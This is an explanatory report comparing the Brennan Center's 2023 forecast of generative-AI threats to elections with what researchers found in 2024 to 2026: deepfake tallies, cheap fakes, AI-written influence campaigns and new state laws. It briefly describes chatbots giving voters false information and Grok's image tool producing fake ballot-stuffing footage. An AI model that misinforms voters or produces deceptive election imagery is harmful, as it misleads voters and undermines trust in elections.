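# The Brennan Center's 2023 forecast of AI risks to elections, compared with what happened in 2024

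## What the 2023 analysis predicted

Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, reached the general public in late 2022 and early 2023, as the 2024 American presidential campaign was getting under way. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law, published an early and detailed analysis of what the technology could do to elections, *How AI Puts Elections at Risk and the Needed Safeguards*, by Mekela Panditharatne and Noah Giansiracusa. A licensed reprint is dated June 13, 2023. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa warned that generative AI could fill the 2024 elections with disinformation, which is false information spread in order to deceive.

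The Brennan Center was founded in 1995 and named after the Supreme Court justice William J. Brennan Jr. It describes itself in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), by Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, as "nonpartisan" and "part think tank, part advocacy group." Its positions on voting are mostly those of American liberals, such as opposition to voter ID laws. Panditharatne is counsel in the Center's Elections & Government Program and previously worked in environmental litigation. Giansiracusa is a mathematician at Bentley University. According to his biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he has a doctorate in algebraic geometry and wrote the book *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News*. They wrote the 2023 analysis for lawmakers, and about a third of it consists of proposals.

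### Why 2024 looked different

For several years, AI had been able to make photographs of people who don't exist. By mid-2023, anyone could type a description and get a lifelike image of nearly anything within seconds, at little or no cost, and other programs could clone a voice from a small sample of speech. The most visible change was in text. On November 30, 2022, a few weeks after the midterm elections, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a type of AI that writes text. By mid-2023, companies were already building such models into search engines, and researchers had found ways to train small models on the output of large ones, so that people could run their own versions on a laptop.

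Panditharatne and Giansiracusa concluded from this that the 2024 race would be the first national campaign in which ordinary users could fake voices and pictures and run conversational bots at vast scale for almost no money. It would also be the first in which large numbers of voters routinely read material written by AI, whereas earlier software had only selected what they saw. Writing in Fortune that September, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) was equally struck by the novelty but said nobody yet knew how effective the tools would be. He also looked beyond the United States, the subject of the Brennan Center piece, and wrote that 71 percent of people living in democracies would vote in a national election before the end of 2024.

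### The eight predictions

The authors spread their predictions over several pages. Gathered into one list, with numbers added, they are these:

1. Viral deepfakes. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows a person or event falsely. The authors foresaw more viral moments around invented scandals and invented voting glitches.
2. Masses of posts that fake agreement. Someone seeds social media with millions of machine-written posts, and a dishonest story about the election seems to have wide support.
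3. Chatbots that tailor manipulation to each voter. An influence campaign is an organized, usually covert effort to shape opinion, often by or for a state. Here its chatbots talk to voters one at a time, fit the pitch to what they know of each person, and change tactics as the conversation goes on.
4. Fake local news sites. A language model fills an entire site with false stories. The authors worried most about "news deserts," counties with no newspaper left to contradict them.
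5. Floods of comments from invented constituents, which would land on election offices.
6. Better phishing of election offices. Phishing messages pose as a trusted sender to get a password or access to a system; chatbots and cloned voices would make them personal and convincing.
7. Chatbots that misinform voters by mistake. Language models "hallucinate," which is to say that they produce fluent falsehoods, sometimes with footnotes to articles that do not exist.
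8. A growing liar's dividend and a loss of trust. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a real recording as fake, because everyone knows that fakes exist. The authors also feared that voters surrounded by synthetic material would lose faith in accurate sources, election officials among them.

Chatbots can make errors without anyone trying to deceive. Distrust can spread even where no fake is circulating, so even a complete count of deepfakes would not show whether the last prediction came true.

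### The arguments from cost and repetition

Most of the list rests on two arguments, one of which is about cost. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa wrote that in 2016, Russian state-affiliated organizations employed hundreds of people and had more than a million dollars a month to try to influence the American election. With generative AI, a similar or far bigger effort would need a fraction of the staff and less money. The posts would also read better. Mistranslations and misused idioms had often exposed the Russian posts, and a language model does not produce such errors.

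The figures match those in a February 2018 indictment by a District of Columbia grand jury, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, but they cover more than the work aimed at the United States. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, employed hundreds of people, and its monthly budget passed $1.25 million by September 2016. That money funded Project Lakhta, an operation that also addressed audiences inside Russia and in several other countries. The department that worked on the United States had somewhat more than eighty employees in July 2016. That is still a large staff for impersonating Americans, but it is a much lower starting point for the comparison than the 2023 analysis implied.

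The indictment also describes the work. "Specialists" worked day and night shifts, posting as invented Americans in American time zones and using lists of US holidays. A language model can take over much of that. Other employees toured nine American states to gather intelligence, arranged for computer servers in the country, bought advertisements, staged rallies and paid real Americans to promote or disparage candidates. Generating text automatically saves little on any of this. It also doesn't bring readers. The Agency's group pages had hundreds of thousands of followers by 2016, two years after the project began. The cost argument is therefore much stronger for producing propaganda than for getting people to look at it.

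The other argument is that generative models are well suited to producing election falsehoods because they work best when a request resembles their training data, and American election falsehoods hardly change from one cycle to the next. Stories about rigged voting machines and fraudulent mail ballots recur, as do sinister explanations for small glitches that officials fix within hours. The models had therefore already been trained on plenty of this material, which the authors called "a potential ticking time bomb." The analysis also cited a related case from outside elections, in which researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for a message in the style of Soviet propaganda blaming the US government for creating HIV, and received one.

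Anyone can copy and paste a falsehood that recurs every two years, without using AI. The Brennan Center's example of visual misinformation was pictures of discarded mail ballots, which people had used to mislead in both 2020 and 2022. Such pictures can be cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or miscaptioning real footage. Repetition explains why a model would be good at producing election lies, but it is less clear whether a liar would need a model. Fact-checkers also find it easier to prepare for a story they have seen before.

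### "Could" and "will"

The predictions in the 2023 analysis are worded with varying certainty. Most use "could," though chatbots "can" help build fake news sites. Only the prediction about chatbot errors uses "will likely," for voters encountering misinformation. A plain "will" appears in the two "firsts," which concern the tools people would have, and in the statement that AI tools "will leave distinct footprints in future elections," which was very likely to prove true. The analysis gives no probabilities. Its quantities are vague, such as "an uptick," "millions of posts" and "a fraction of the personnel," with no baseline and no date for checking them beyond a general reference to 2024.

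The analysis was restrained by the standards of the time. The Knight Institute paper *Don't Panic Yet* collects other early predictions, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon." The Center's own publicity was less restrained. Three days after publishing the analysis, the Center told subscribers in a newsletter, *New voter suppression laws in the states* (2023), that AI tools had the potential to "wreak havoc in our elections."

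Cautious predictions are hard to test, because a claim that something could happen is consistent with almost any outcome, including one in which it never happens. The Brennan Center was also asking for safeguards, so a quiet election might mean that the danger was small or that somebody had dealt with it. Such claims are easier to check if occurrence, scale and effect are treated separately. Occurrence is whether the thing happened, and scale is how much of it there was and how many people it reached. Effect is the hardest to establish, because it means a measurable change in something such as what people believed, whether they turned out, or how they voted. A yes on one question does not imply a yes on the next, since a fake may reach no one, or may reach millions of people without changing any votes.

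### The examples, put to the same test

The Brennan Center's 2023 analysis opened with the case of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago. On February 27, 2023, the eve of the vote, a Twitter account named Chicago Lakefront News posted a picture of Vallas with an audio track, as Kahn (2023) described in Fortune. In the audio, a voice like Vallas's said that "in my day" a policeman could kill 17 or 18 people and no one would "bat an eye." According to CBS News' *Vallas campaign condemns deepfake video posted to Twitter*, the clip drew thousands of views before Twitter removed it and suspended the account. A computer scientist who reviewed it for the station thought the fake audio was "pretty well made," and a journalism teacher said it was unclear exactly how it was made. The Brennan Center called the clip a "likely" product of generative AI, so it probably counts as a small-scale occurrence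 of AI deception in an election, but nobody in these accounts measured its effect.

Another video from the same day appeared to show President Biden announcing a military draft of 20-year-olds because of Ukraine and Taiwan. A misleading tweet about it gained over 8 million views. Snopes found that the footage came from the show of Jack Posobiec, a far-right commentator, who appeared right after it and told viewers that AI had made it. Posobiec's tweet left that out, and another account presented the draft as breaking news. Snopes rated the claim "Miscaptioned." AI generated the video, but people deceived viewers by omitting that fact, an old cheap fake technique, so the 8 million views are weak evidence of what AI added.

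On foreign influence campaigns, the analysis cited "Wolf News," an invented broadcaster. Graphika, a firm that tracks such campaigns, identified it in *Deepfake It Till You Make It* as the first known case of a state-aligned operation promoting video of AI-generated people. The pro-Chinese campaign, which researchers call Spamouflage, used stock avatars from a commercial British video service as presenters. Graphika described "limited instances." The videos were poor and drew fewer than 300 views each, according to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*.

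The fifth prediction, about invented constituents, rests on an experiment that the authors misdescribed. They wrote that a researcher had "duped Idaho state officials" in 2019. The researcher, Max Weiss, explained in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* that he had targeted a federal website, Medicaid.gov, which was taking comments on Idaho's plan to change its public health insurance. He generated comments with the smallest version of GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, and wrote a program to submit them automatically. Over four days in October 2019, the site accepted 1,001 of them, or 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments it received. Weiss then withdrew them. When 108 people tried to tell a sample of the fakes from real comments, they classified the fakes correctly 49.63 percent of the time, about as often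 as they would have by guessing.

No election office was involved, but the result supports the prediction better than the looser description suggests, because human readers had already failed to detect comments from a weak 2019 model. Weiss also recalled that in 2017, bots sent the Federal Communications Commission millions of comments on net neutrality, made by swapping synonyms into set sentences. Analysts could later identify those comments by their wording. Flooding a comment site did not require generative AI, but generative AI made the comments harder to detect.

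The 2023 analysis used an example from Gabon to explain the liar's dividend. Gabon's president spent months abroad for medical treatment in 2018, rumors spread at home, and the government released a video to prove that he was alive. Opponents called it a forgery. The video was probably genuine, but the possibility of a convincing fake made the charge plausible. The example fits a little awkwardly, because the president's critics were the ones who gained from the doubt. Later in 2023, Lawrence Norden, who directs the Center's elections work, described the more usual sense in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to a Senate forum. He expected politicians and others in future elections to deny true events by claiming that the evidence was AI-generated (Norden, 2023).

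### What the authors left for later, and whom they addressed

Voter suppression means stopping or deterring eligible people from voting, through deception, intimidation or removal from the rolls. The June 2023 analysis has one sentence predicting that "malign actors" could use generative AI to suppress votes or get around election security. The analysis stated that it was concentrating on disinformation and that other analyses would follow. The Center covered voter suppression at length in *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression*, published in April 2024.

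The authors addressed their proposed safeguards to federal agencies, AI developers, social media companies, Congress and the state legislatures. The federal agencies they named were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect election systems, and the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance. They wanted one agency to take the lead. They urged Congress and the state legislatures to act quickly and without "partisan bickering."

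## Fabricated recordings of candidates and the laws against them

Viral deepfakes were first on the Brennan Center's list of dangers. The Center correctly predicted that they would occur: several research teams have since tried to count them, and every team found some. The totals range from 78 to 231 cases, in a year when more than 60 countries held national elections.

### The counts

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organization based in Switzerland, covered the most countries. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) includes all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and lists 215 incidents involving generative AI. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one incident. Candidates and parties produced 25 percent of the incidents and foreign actors 20 percent, while 46 percent had no known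 source.

IPIE also reported that 69 percent of the incidents were harmful. Its press release uses two wordings for this, that the incidents were "cataloged as having a harmful role" and that they were "portrayed" that way. "Portrayed" is more accurate because the panel took its incidents from media coverage. The panel added that the impact of any technology on a particular election remains difficult to measure.

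In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in elections that the magazine WIRED had collected during 2024. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of them, which included parodies and wrong answers from chatbots. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, the aim was apparently to improve campaign material. One Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters.

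Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Their spreadsheet, Princeton University's *WIRED data*, lists a voice actor at $250 for an hour. The low estimates are convincing for a single recording but less so for bulk text. For an Iranian operation, the spreadsheet lists an editor at $9 to $24 a page, so a thousand pages would cost at least $9,000.

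The German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, began a list of deepfakes in September 2023. Its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. Sixty-nine percent included AI-generated audio, and only 20 percent included images.

The largest collection for a single country has the opposite mix. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, gathered 414 items about American politics from an existing database, fact-checkers and Google Alerts. They dropped items that were no longer available, had not appeared on a major social platform or fell outside May to December 2024. The remaining 231 comprised 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips.

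### One week in August

Postiglione and colleagues recorded 149 of the deepfakes in that collection, or 64.5 percent, on six days: 17 on August 14, 27 on August 15, 27 on August 17, 50 on August 18, 13 on August 19 and 15 on August 20. They recorded the other 82 over the remaining 239 days of the study, about one every three days.

Postiglione and colleagues connect the surge with the Democratic National Convention and suggest that deepfakes tend to appear three or four days before a major event, although they call the correlation weak. They date the convention's opening to August 21, but it opened on August 19, so two of the six days fell during the convention. They also found no increase before the presidential debate in September or the vice-presidential debate in October, which would be surprising if major events were the cause.

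NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024), published on August 16, described an image generator with relatively few restrictions that the social network X had added to its chatbot, Grok, that week. NPR's reporters used it to make what looked like security footage of people stuffing ballot drop boxes, a false story from 2020. ChatGPT refused the same request. X seemed to be adding limits after the launch. By Friday, Grok would no longer draw people holding guns, but it suggested a "banana gun," and some of the resulting guns looked real.

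Nearly three-quarters of the items in the American collection are images, and Elon Musk, the owner of X, appears in 38 of them, more than President Biden does. Much of the largest recorded surge in American election deepfakes may have come from people trying out Grok, but this is an inference that nobody has tested. Part of the surge may also have been in news coverage, because journalists were writing about the new tool and reproducing examples, which a Google Alert for "deepfake" would have caught. The items from the week before August 21 averaged 22,809 likes, against 60,978 for the rest.

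### Why the lists disagree

GMF found 36 deepfakes connected with the American election, and Postiglione and colleagues found 231. Much of the gap comes from what each group counted as one case. GMF's *Spitting Images* combines deepfakes that tell the same story at about the same time into one entry, and it requires credible press coverage for each entry. A few dozen Grok pictures on one theme could therefore count as one case for GMF and a few dozen for Postiglione's team. GMF also left out text, which IPIE and WIRED included.

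Judgments of harm also differ. IPIE based its 69 percent on how the press described each incident, while Kapoor and Narayanan based their 50 percent on their own reading of what the maker intended. Both figures can be right, since a chatbot's wrong answer can harm a voter even if nobody intended to deceive. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, merged two of the trackers and sorted the contents into seven categories, including informing, campaigning, defaming and spoofing.

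All the lists include only cases that a journalist or fact-checker noticed. GMF mainly followed English-language media, and it reported that many of its cases began in WhatsApp groups rather than in public. In Bangladesh, Rahman and Dip (2024) found fake audio of supposed phone calls between politicians. Fact-checkers had ignored the clips because few people were sharing them, so they never entered the statistics. The totals are best read as minimums, especially for audio. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, argue that missing data and weak disclosure of political ads still prevent firm conclusions.

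### Cheap fakes were far more common

The News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, logged 941 false items about the presidential race. Its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* reports that 6 percent involved AI. The most common tactic, used in 147 items, was making a claim without evidence. Using the same data, Kapoor and Narayanan counted seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes.

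In India, the fact-checking organization BOOM published 258 election fact-checks between March and May 2024. Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, counted 12 that involved AI, of which nine were voice clones and three were deepfake videos. Another 111 concerned old or unrelated footage and 53 concerned material cropped or edited without AI, together nearly 14 times the number of AI cases. A professor in Jodhpur whose department runs a detection tool had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes and received 800 to 1,000. Kiran Garimella, who studies WhatsApp in India, said AI made up "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen, as quoted in BusinessWorld's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

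For Bangladesh's January 2024 election, Rahman and Dip found three deepfakes among 157 debunked items, or 1.9 percent, while altered pictures and videos made up 43.9 percent of the techniques. The ratio of more than 20 to 1 is rough, because the techniques other than deepfakes already add up to 99.9 percent, so the two percentages can't have the same base.

Fact-checkers choose what to check, and a good voice clone is harder to expose than a recycled video. Even so, there would have to be many times more undetected clones than detected ones to reverse these results.

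### Slovakia, India and Indonesia

The recording that alarmed people most appeared just before the 2024 cycle, two days before Slovakia's election of September 30, 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of people heard the recording. A former judge and a former member of parliament shared it. Slovak law bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before an election, so officials could say only that the clip concerned the chairman of one of the parties, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*. Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico, won the election.

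There is no good evidence that the clip changed the result, and the margin makes it doubtful. Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead, by nearly 150,000 votes, so a very large share of the listeners would have had to change sides. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point instead to an electorate already susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key role in galvanizing disenchanted voters, but describes its own analysis as "speculative and hypothetical." The Slovak case does show that a fake can reach a real audience at the worst possible moment.

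India also had deceptive clips. Shortly before Delhi voted, some used cloned voices of Hindi news anchors to present invented opinion polls that put one candidate ahead. But much of the AI material was openly artificial. New Lines Magazine reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi shared an AI video of himself dancing and wrote that he had enjoyed it. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan, including fact-checkers, officials and, in India, the consultants and influencers who make such content. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment.

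In Indonesia, the most prominent use of AI involved no false claim. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of past human rights abuses, campaigned with AI-generated cartoon avatars that made him look cuddly, and he won the presidency. Nobody has separated the effect of the avatars from that of his other advantages. Kapoor and Narayanan note that cartoons would have cost a presidential campaign very little without AI. Still, millions of voters saw a softened image of him that a count of deceptive deepfakes would not include.

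### Supply and demand

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that cheaper fakes did not produce more successful ones because supply was never what limited misinformation. Fakes still have to find an audience, and people look for information that suits what they already believe. They are less skeptical when they find it, so a crude edit is good enough for them, while people on the other side will reject the message however polished it is. Extra fakes therefore compete for the attention of the same small group of partisans, who were already consuming plenty of misinformation.

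Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of pictures Donald Trump posted in August 2024, which suggested that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Several were AI-generated. Two were real photographs of a Trump supporter in a "Swifties for Trump" shirt, and the campaign could have produced more of these by handing out shirts. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and a failed 1912 bill to ban editing photographs without the subject's consent.

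Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their argument applies best to polarized, close races where the parties can reach voters equally well. The Atlantic Council (2024) suggested that local contests might be less resilient because they get less press attention. The argument also concerns beliefs that people want to hold. Hardly anyone wants to believe a wrong polling date for partisan reasons, so the argument applies less to deception about how to vote, such as the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire.

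Daepp and colleagues disagree with it more directly. Their evidence suggests that fear of legal trouble and lost reputation, along with the social setting, held Indian creators back. If they are right, deepfakes could multiply as soon as politicians stop being embarrassed by them, whereas better tools will change little if low demand is the limit.

### Is trust eroding?

In its 2025 report *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections*, the Brennan Center conceded that the worst cases, including large-scale AI disinformation campaigns and attacks on election infrastructure, "did not come to pass." It also acknowledged that nobody had identified a direct, quantifiable effect on any election's outcome. The Center argues, with examples but no measurements, that misuse of AI is doing slower harm by eroding public trust and giving liars an excuse.

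In 2024, partisans on both sides tried to exploit the liar's dividend by dismissing genuine material as AI-generated. Trump falsely claimed in August that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were AI-generated, Fortune (2024) reported. He had said the same of a montage of his own gaffes, according to PolitiFact. When relatives of Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, posed in support of Trump, people online dismissed the genuine photograph as AI, according to the News Literacy Project's *Track the trends*. Despite their skepticism, Kapoor and Narayanan list the liar's dividend among the real dangers of synthetic media.

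In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw a made-up response from the politician. Claiming misinformation raised support for the politician more than apologizing or staying silent did. The claim worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video, and it did not lower general trust in the media. The researchers did this work before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

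An earlier British experiment gives the Brennan Center more support. Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed about 2,000 people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. More people were unsure about the deepfake than were fooled by it, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

AI is a poor explanation for how trust in elections has changed. After the 2024 vote, 88 percent of voters told the Pew Research Center that officials had run the elections well, up from 59 percent in 2020. Among Trump's voters, the share rose from 21 percent when he lost to 93 percent when he won. By March 2026, 34 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that their state or local government would run fair and accurate elections, according to a PBS News/NPR/Marist poll cited in Peak of Trending's *85% of Americans Fear AI and Deepfakes* (2026). Some of that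 may be due to AI, but a modest effect would be hard to detect among swings this large and so closely tied to who won. The Center's claim is plausible for trust in news on social media but unproven for trust in elections.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

AI's share of election falsehoods has since grown. Before the Philippine midterms of May 2025, fact-checkers saw AI fakes become more frequent and more deceptive, although simpler manipulations remained more common, according to VERA Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*. That October, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 percent of the vote.

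*2026 election misinformation trends* (Raso, 2026) analyzed 528 falsehoods about Bangladesh's February 2026 election and found that about 12 percent were made or altered with AI, up from 1.9 percent in a study of the election two years earlier. Raso drew on nine fact-checking organizations instead of four and counted all AI content, not only deepfake videos. The 2026 election was also more competitive, since the main opposition party had boycotted the previous one. Still, the differences in method alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold rise. AI videos falsely announced that at least two candidates had withdrawn. Yet more than half of the cases were graphic cards imitating news outlets. In the last 48 hours, when election falsehoods peaked at 95, fact-checkers found only 11 AI items, and that count included other political topics.

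In the United States, the parties themselves became more willing to use deepfakes. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a deepfake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, with a small AI label. The words came from an interview he had given in print, but no footage of him saying them existed. The explanation from Daepp and colleagues gives reason to watch for this kind of change, since the committee published the video under its own name and evidently did not fear for its reputation.

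Voters expected worse from the midterms of November 2026. In the Marist poll, 85 percent thought it likely that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about them, with little difference between the parties. The poll did not measure how much of this content voters had seen. In August the Brennan Center published a brief, "Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?", whose title is much less certain than the one from 2023. Hendrix (2026) discussed the brief with Lawrence Norden in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Postiglione and colleagues' study of the 2024 race did not appear until 2026, so a comparable count for the midterms may not be available for some time.

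### What became of the safeguards

In 2023 the Brennan Center asked the Federal Election Commission to extend its disclosure rules to all forms of online political advertising, including paid influencers and promoted posts. The Commission's main decision on AI was instead about a petition from the watchdog group Public Citizen, which wanted the federal ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applied to deepfakes. House Democrats also pressed the Commission after the Grok launch, and its leadership cited the First Amendment, according to OECD's *House Democrats urge FEC to regulate X's Grok-2 over election deepfakes* (2024).

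In September 2024 the Commission declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban applies whatever technology a person uses. The ban mainly covers campaigns that pretend to speak for an opponent and people who pretend to raise money for a candidate. It doesn't cover most of what ordinary users post, and it doesn't require labels on AI-generated content. The following spring the Commission lost its quorum, so it could no longer make rules or penalize violations.

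Congress did less. The Honest Ads Act would extend disclosure rules like those for broadcasters to online ads, and the Brennan Center's 2023 forecast recommended that it also cover the use of AI. In May 2024, a Senate committee approved two other bills, one to prohibit deceptive AI media about federal candidates and one to require labels on AI-made political ads. None of the three bills passed before the 2024 election.

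The states acted much faster. Five had laws on election deepfakes at the end of 2023, and about 28 had them two years later. Most of these states require a label, while a few, including Texas and Minnesota, prohibit deceptive deepfakes for a set period before an election. These prohibitions are closest to the Brennan Center's idea of limiting "the most harmful AI-generated content," and they have had the most trouble in court.

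The main example is California, which in September 2024 prohibited the distribution of materially deceptive election content and required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice in a parody of a Harris campaign ad, sued immediately. Elon Musk had shared the video with a huge audience. The Brennan Center's retrospective seems to describe the same video as Russian-made. A federal judge blocked most of the prohibition within about two weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating free speech. The judge also struck down the requirement for platforms because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what users post. X has also sued over Minnesota's law.

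Watermarking laws have fared better, perhaps because they regulate software companies rather than speakers. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, after a seven-month delay. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems make, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool that checks whether a file came from their system. The law exempts text.

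A law like this would have applied to few of the falsehoods of 2024, since 94 percent of the items in the News Literacy Project's American collection involved no AI. It is also weak against software that people download and alter, a gap the Brennan Center foresaw in 2023. And because a missing watermark doesn't prove that a photo is real, the Act gives little help to a candidate whose opponent calls a photo of a real crowd fake. That candidate would need a record of the photo's origin from the camera itself. A later amendment requires camera and phone makers to offer such records on new devices sold in California, starting in 2028.

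## Influence campaigns written by AI and the companies' promises

California's watermarking law exempts text, yet text was central to the Brennan Center's fears about foreign propaganda. The Center expected state-aligned campaigns to "cut out many intermediaries" by using software to write their posts and talk to voters. Such a campaign can change an election only if the software makes text cheaper, the operators spread it over many accounts without the mistakes that used to expose them, real voters see it, and some of them change their minds. In 2024 several governments and firms got as far as producing the text, but most of them had trouble finding readers.

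### Cheaper text and more accounts

OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had shut down five covert influence operations in three months. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and an Israeli company ran the fifth. By October it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, some of which were aimed at hacking rather than influencing opinion. The operators used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, translate text, debug code, and reply to their own posts to make their accounts look popular.

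The language improved, as the Brennan Center had predicted, although OpenAI named one of the Russian operations "Bad Grammar." Operators also made new mistakes that exposed them. Some pasted in the model's refusal to write what they had asked for.

Networks of automated accounts also appeared. In July 2024 the US Justice Department moved against 968 accounts on X. It said Russians had created them with AI-assisted software to pose as Americans and others. Researchers at Clemson University found a separate network of 686 accounts on X that used language models to post more than 130,000 times, mostly in support of Donald Trump and other Republicans. They could not establish who ran it. These networks are close to the 2023 prediction of posts that fake agreement, though well short of the "millions of posts" in the Brennan Center's version.

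The best measurement of what AI adds to propaganda production comes from a study of DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site mostly copied other outlets' articles until September 2023, when its operators began using a language model to rewrite them. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and that people in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones. This fits the 2023 cost argument well, but the operators might have expanded anyway, and the study had no similar site without AI for comparison. It also didn't measure whether more people read the site.

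DC Weekly was one of a large group of sites, many with names like those of local newspapers, that researchers linked to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. At the end of 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organization that it said had used generative AI to fill a network of at least 100 such sites, with money from Russian military intelligence. The prediction about fake local news therefore came true, but there is no comparable evidence that residents of news deserts read these sites.

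### The campaigns that found an audience

OpenAI rated the first five influence operations it reported on a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads, and none got past the second step. In August 2024 it banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that had written about both American presidential candidates. Most of the posts OpenAI identified from that operation had few or no likes, shares or comments. Meta said after the elections that it had removed about 20 new covert operations worldwide in 2024 and that AI had given such groups only "incremental" gains. It also said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections. That percentage is a weak measure of AI-written text, because fact-checkers usually can't recognize it and have little reason to check individual comments.

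American intelligence officials took a similar view that September. They said Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other country, and that AI was speeding up foreign influence efforts but was not yet a revolutionary tool. In an August report quoted by the Atlantic Council, Microsoft's analysts had already noted a partial move away from AI, writing that many actors had "pivoted back to techniques that have proven effective in the past," such as simple edits and stolen logos.

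The Russian material that many Americans saw supports Microsoft's observation. In September 2024 a video accused Kamala Harris of injuring a girl in a hit-and-run years earlier. Microsoft attributed it to a Russian group it calls Storm-1516, which had hired an actor to play the victim and released the story through a new website posing as a San Francisco television station. The video received millions of views. In October a man claiming to be a former student of Tim Walz accused him of abuse in another widely viewed video. Intelligence officials attributed it to Russia too and said it showed signs of manipulation, but outside experts disagreed about how much of it AI had made. Later that month Russian propagandists filmed someone tearing up ballots marked for Trump, supposedly in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The county's election board quickly identified the ballots as fake.

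These operations needed a performer or props, an accusation people wanted to repeat, and real influencers to repeat it. AI could produce the surrounding articles cheaply, but it had little to do with why people watched.

Romania is the hardest case to classify. In December 2024, its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, in which Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, had come first. The court mentioned AI among the improper techniques used in the campaign, but the intelligence documents the government released were mainly about paid influencers and some 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts. No one has shown how many votes the accounts changed, or that AI was important to them.

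### Why more propaganda may not persuade more people

In *Don't Panic Yet*, published in July 2025, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay gave the fullest account of why AI had limited influence on the 2024 elections. They think the main constraint was people's attention. A person can read only so much, and in an election season political messages already compete with one another and with entertainment. Most people also get their news from a few sources they know, so a flood of text from strangers will mostly go unread. This complements the argument that demand for fakes is weak, but it also applies to propaganda that is true.

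Their other main point is that mass persuasion rarely works well, even for those who can pay for an audience. Total spending on the 2024 American elections was more than $15 billion. Yet Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on whom people chose in general elections. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and detected only very small effects on turnout. A foreign operator with invented accounts starts with less trust and a smaller budget for reaching people than an American campaign.

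Simon and Altay argue that AI cuts the cost of writing a separate message for each voter but not the cost of delivering it. The sender also needs good data on each person, which may be missing, outdated or illegal to use, and voters tend to dislike messages that seem to draw on too much information about them. In the experiments they cite, messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader were on average no more persuasive than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

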